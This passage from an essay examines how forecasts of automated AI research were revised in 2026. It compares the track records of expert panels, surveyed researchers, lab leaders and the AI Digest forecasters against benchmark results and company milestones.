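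A podcaster, a board member and a research group led by a former insider all moved to early dates within about a week, as one would expect if public evidence drives revisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also moved together in 2025, when the evidence favored later dates.

But the November revisions also support the private-information explanation. METR's report was public, but it relied on records that only Anthropic's staff had been able to see. Since at least April, lab researchers had expected automated AI research sooner than the AI Futures Project did, and the project's forecasts caught up with theirs only after an outside evaluator had looked at the records. Mowshowitz instead thinks many people were correcting an earlier mistake, and should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying months before.

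Some outsiders had already revised their views based on their own evidence. Earlier in 2026, without access to any lab's records, Redwood Research found that AI's time horizon was around 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. Its forecast had assumed a ratio of about 4, so it came to expect faster progress that year.

The November revisions were not independent of one another, so they are much weaker evidence than four people reaching the same conclusion separately would be. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working on the essay with him, and he took one of his main examples from conversations with Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Three days after the essay came out, Patel published his interview with Christiano. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was already moving his dates earlier,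 wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview had pushed him further.

At least one person, Tadepalli (2026), largely endorsed METR's findings in a post and then became less comfortable with that position over the following weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that its report has no bearing on whether an automated AI researcher would soon lead to AI that is better than experts at everything. Sceptics mostly doubt this second step, because they expect it to require data from fields outside AI research. The report therefore gave them no reason to change their minds between October and November.

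### When the definition changes with the date

Tadepalli's distinction also applies to changes in a single forecaster's predictions. Kokotajlo's median appears to have moved 20 years earlier during 2020, but the new date was for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how things turned out. That could come well before AGI. In November 2023 he gave 2027 for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. In January 2026 he gave December 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, and that August he gave a 50% chance of AI that can do AI research before 2029. Some of the roughly two-year difference between the last two forecasts comes from the change of milestone, because AI that can do AI research should come first.

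Second-hand reports can also change the definition. Hyperdimensional describes OpenAI as expecting "a fully automated workforce in about two years", but the company had announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher", which might still leave some of the work to people. Someone who read only the essay could think OpenAI had made a bolder prediction than it had.

Forecasters can also change the conditions attached to a forecast. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues decided that all their dates would assume AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that their dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate delays, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed there would be no such delays. A forecaster who had allowed for a slowdown would have given an earlier date in August without changing their mind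 about how fast AI could improve.

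## Which forecasts have held up so far

Nobody can check the forecasts of automated AI research yet, because it hasn't happened and most of the predicted dates are still in the future. But insiders, expert panels and surveyed researchers have all made shorter-term predictions that can now be checked. Panels and surveyed researchers have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. Most of the lab leaders' boldest claims have either turned out wrong or not reached their deadlines, and their clearest success is a goal that OpenAI set and says it met.

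### Panels and tournaments

In 2021, forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters greatly underestimated progress. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters' predictions were again too low, and AI experts' predictions were even lower. Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist behind the contest, predicted much more accurately. The best MATH score that year, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, close to the middle.

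A larger test began in the summer of 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of their shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. On AI, however, both underestimated scores on MATH and two other benchmarks, and the superforecasters did so by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

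The institute's current panel, LEAP, has made similar errors. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

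The error is smaller than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so they were off by about three. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but three different ones between them.

LEAP's forecast of the time horizon also looks too low. In spring 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is roughly one doubling every seven months, which matches the older of the two trends in METR's data. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

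If the 80% horizon has kept pace with METR's latest trend, it was about 10 hours by November, roughly three times the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. It would also have passed eight hours two years earlier than the superforecasters' median forecast and four years earlier than the experts'. The 10-hour figure is an estimate, but only a large error would bring it down to 3.4 hours.

The panel's best-known miss was its forecast about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Two months later a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Computer checks confirmed both proofs.

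One in five events forecast at 20% should happen, so a 20% forecast isn't necessarily wrong when the event happens. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Because this event happened, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. About a quarter of the experts had given at least 50%, so they did reasonably well.

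### The Expert Survey's milestones

In October 2023, respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave several tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. One was to take a one-sentence instruction, download an open language model and fine-tune it (train it further) until it did better on a chosen benchmark. Others were to build a website that takes payments and to produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular artist.

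AI had probably met the first milestone by the end of 2025, when models were already scoring above human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that includes fine-tuning a small model. AI can very likely build the website too, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Judging whether AI can produce the song would require a listening test.

The survey's 2028 dates are less precise than they look because they rest partly on fitted curves. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents only about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A task could also count as feasible before anyone had built a system to do it, so the lack of a demonstration can't easily prove a forecast wrong, though a demonstration can prove it right.

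The respondents expected only six of the 39 tasks to take more than ten years, and four of those six were research tasks: replicating a machine learning paper, writing one, proving publishable theorems, and solving a long-standing problem in mathematics without further human input. The survey's chart places the last of these after 2047. If OpenAI's agents needed no human help with Navier–Stokes, they met this milestone more than twenty years early.

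Mathematics is the clearest case in which surveyed researchers were too pessimistic about how soon AI could do research. This may be partly because a computer can check a proof, but not whether reviewers will find a machine learning paper interesting.

AI researchers have not always erred in the same direction. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, so researchers in 2016 had apparently expected faster progress on many of these tasks than researchers later thought likely.

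### What the companies predicted

The LEAP report collected several dated claims by lab leaders. The table adds OpenAI's research intern and the results up to December 2026.

| Who | When | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI surpasses any single human by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
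| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI "probably" during Donald Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | By 2027, AI equal to Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Open |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Failed for the US as a whole |
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years | Open until 2030 |
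| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | Open until 2035 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

Musk's claim that AI would surpass any single human failed by a wide margin. AI would have to do everything a skilled person can do, but in Epoch AI's tests almost a year after the deadline, none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task.

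Whether Amodei's prediction about code held up depends on whose code he meant. One LEAP panelist took it to mean 90% of coding in the United States and called it "a fantastic dud". The panelist was surely right on that reading, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and few American companies can have relied on AI more heavily than the company that makes Claude. If Amodei meant only Anthropic's code, his prediction was much closer, but the company probably still didn't reach 90% in the time he predicted.

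Of the insiders' forecasts, the one for OpenAI's automated research intern has held up best. Altman announced the goal in an October 2025 livestream. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), a reprint of an Engadget report, quotes him as saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have the intern by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had the intern.

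Fortune reported that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics", and no outside group appears to have checked. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving those out could easily inflate the success rate if agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to judge.

The company's other figures make the claim plausible. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, they had worked less than the staff did. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. Staff also asked one another for technical help less often, and one team ended its help sessions because attendance had fallen.

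But agents did very little high-level planning, which is consistent with an intern who carries out other people's projects. The system OpenAI aims to have by March 2028 is supposed to set its own research questions, so the company's first success is weak evidence about whether it will meet that goal.

### Forecasters who expected AI soon

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, offers a fairer test of the insiders' outlook, because everyone answered the same questions with a set deadline. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which put the group closer to lab leaders than to most surveyed researchers. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

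Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, while the survey was open, so the table gives starting points from before and after the announcement where the two differ substantially.

| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
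| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

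The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on two, which is a much better record than in the earlier contests. This suggests that people who expect automated AI research early don't always exaggerate near-term progress.

Some of the accuracy was luck. On FrontierMath, people who answered before o3 were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. These errors largely cancelled out, so the combined forecast was within one point of the outcome. People also judged their uncertainty about benchmarks well. Their 80% ranges contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark, but their ranges for revenue did so only 58% of the time.

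The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because it started from OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year the three companies were earning roughly $6.4 billion. Forecasters also underestimated revenue growth, even those who expected transformative AI within five years. Many expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the higher starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold.

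Some of the forecasters with the earliest dates for automated AI research were among those who did best. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Cotra came third out of 413 forecasters, Thomas Larsen 16th and his colleague Kokotajlo 41st. Larsen and Kokotajlo both did worst on RE-Bench, the benchmark most directly about AI research, where they overestimated progress.

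On the benchmark questions, forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by then, a difference that could easily be chance. The results therefore give no reason to prefer the earlier group's date. The AI Futures Project points out that the group as a whole was right about benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively indicate" that 2030 is about right.

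### Milestones from the interviews

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed researchers, who named milestones that would show automated AI research was getting close. Field, the study's first author, later wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that AI had since reached some of them.

One forecast was that AI would reach top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done so, but the interviewees deserve little credit for foresight. The study dates OpenAI's gold medal to August 2025, the month the interviews began.

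Another was an AI system that trains and deploys a new machine learning model by itself. Field cites a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent changes some training code, trains a model, keeps the change if it helped, and repeats. The program trains models but apparently doesn't deploy them. Field also cites the company Sakana's AI Scientist, which has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers. Workshops usually accept papers more readily than main conferences, so this falls short of the Expert Survey's milestone for writing a paper.

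Four interviewees described progress as a move from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of more than 40 hours. By November 2026, little more than a year after the interviews, METR's time horizon had reached about a working week. But METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software work, and models probably fail about half of the tasks of that length, so AI has met only part of this milestone.

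A lab researcher had expected coding tools to make them about five times as fast. Judging by what Anthropic's staff reported about their own speed in 2026, this was reasonable and perhaps too cautious.

Overall, AI met or partly met these milestones quickly, and people still direct the research. The interviewees predicted fairly well what AI would do next. It's less clear that their milestones were good signs of automated AI research, since AI has met several of them and no AI yet runs the whole research cycle.

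### Why a good record may not carry over

RE-Bench illustrates the difference between predicting benchmark scores and predicting automation. METR built it to measure how far AI could automate AI research. The AI Digest forecasters correctly predicted that models would beat human experts' scores by the end of 2025. Yet a year later Anthropic wrote that its newest model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Epoch AI explains that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

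Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still give a late date for automation. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, and says the two disagreed less about future benchmark scores than about how much those scores mean. A year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement, because both expected roughly the same results.

Bayes' rule shows how little such results should change a person's mind. Suppose Elena thinks it equally likely that AI will take over AI research in 2028 or in 2045. If the first view is right, she thinks there is a 60% chance of a certain benchmark score this year. If the second is right, the chance is 50%. When a model reaches the score, her probability for 2028 should rise to

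(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 55%.

Ten independent results like this would bring her estimate to about 86%. But benchmark results are far from independent, since one better model can raise ten scores at once. The panels' repeated underestimates aren't independent either. They are good evidence that many experts expected too little from AI in recent years, but they aren't ten separate reasons to expect automation in 2028.

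The companies' record is even harder to use, because many of their claims can't be proven wrong. Altman called the intern "plausible", which would still have been true if OpenAI had missed the date. Since OpenAI met it, people can count the statement as a success. A stated probability could have been scored either way. Journalists may also repeat predictions that came true and forget those that didn't, so famous predictions are a poor sample of all the predictions insiders have made.

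No forecaster has a track record on the last stage of automation, because it hasn't happened yet. Someone could have predicted every step from four-minute tasks to week-long ones and still be wrong about when AI will choose research questions well, and an expert who underestimated programming scores could be right that choosing questions will take much longer.

The early forecasts can be tested first. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, Kokotajlo and his co-authors will have been wrong about the likely year, though that wouldn't show that the surveyed researchers' much later dates were right. If a lab does reach the milestone in 2027, the surveyed researchers' date for automating the AI researcher's job will have been at least twenty years too late.
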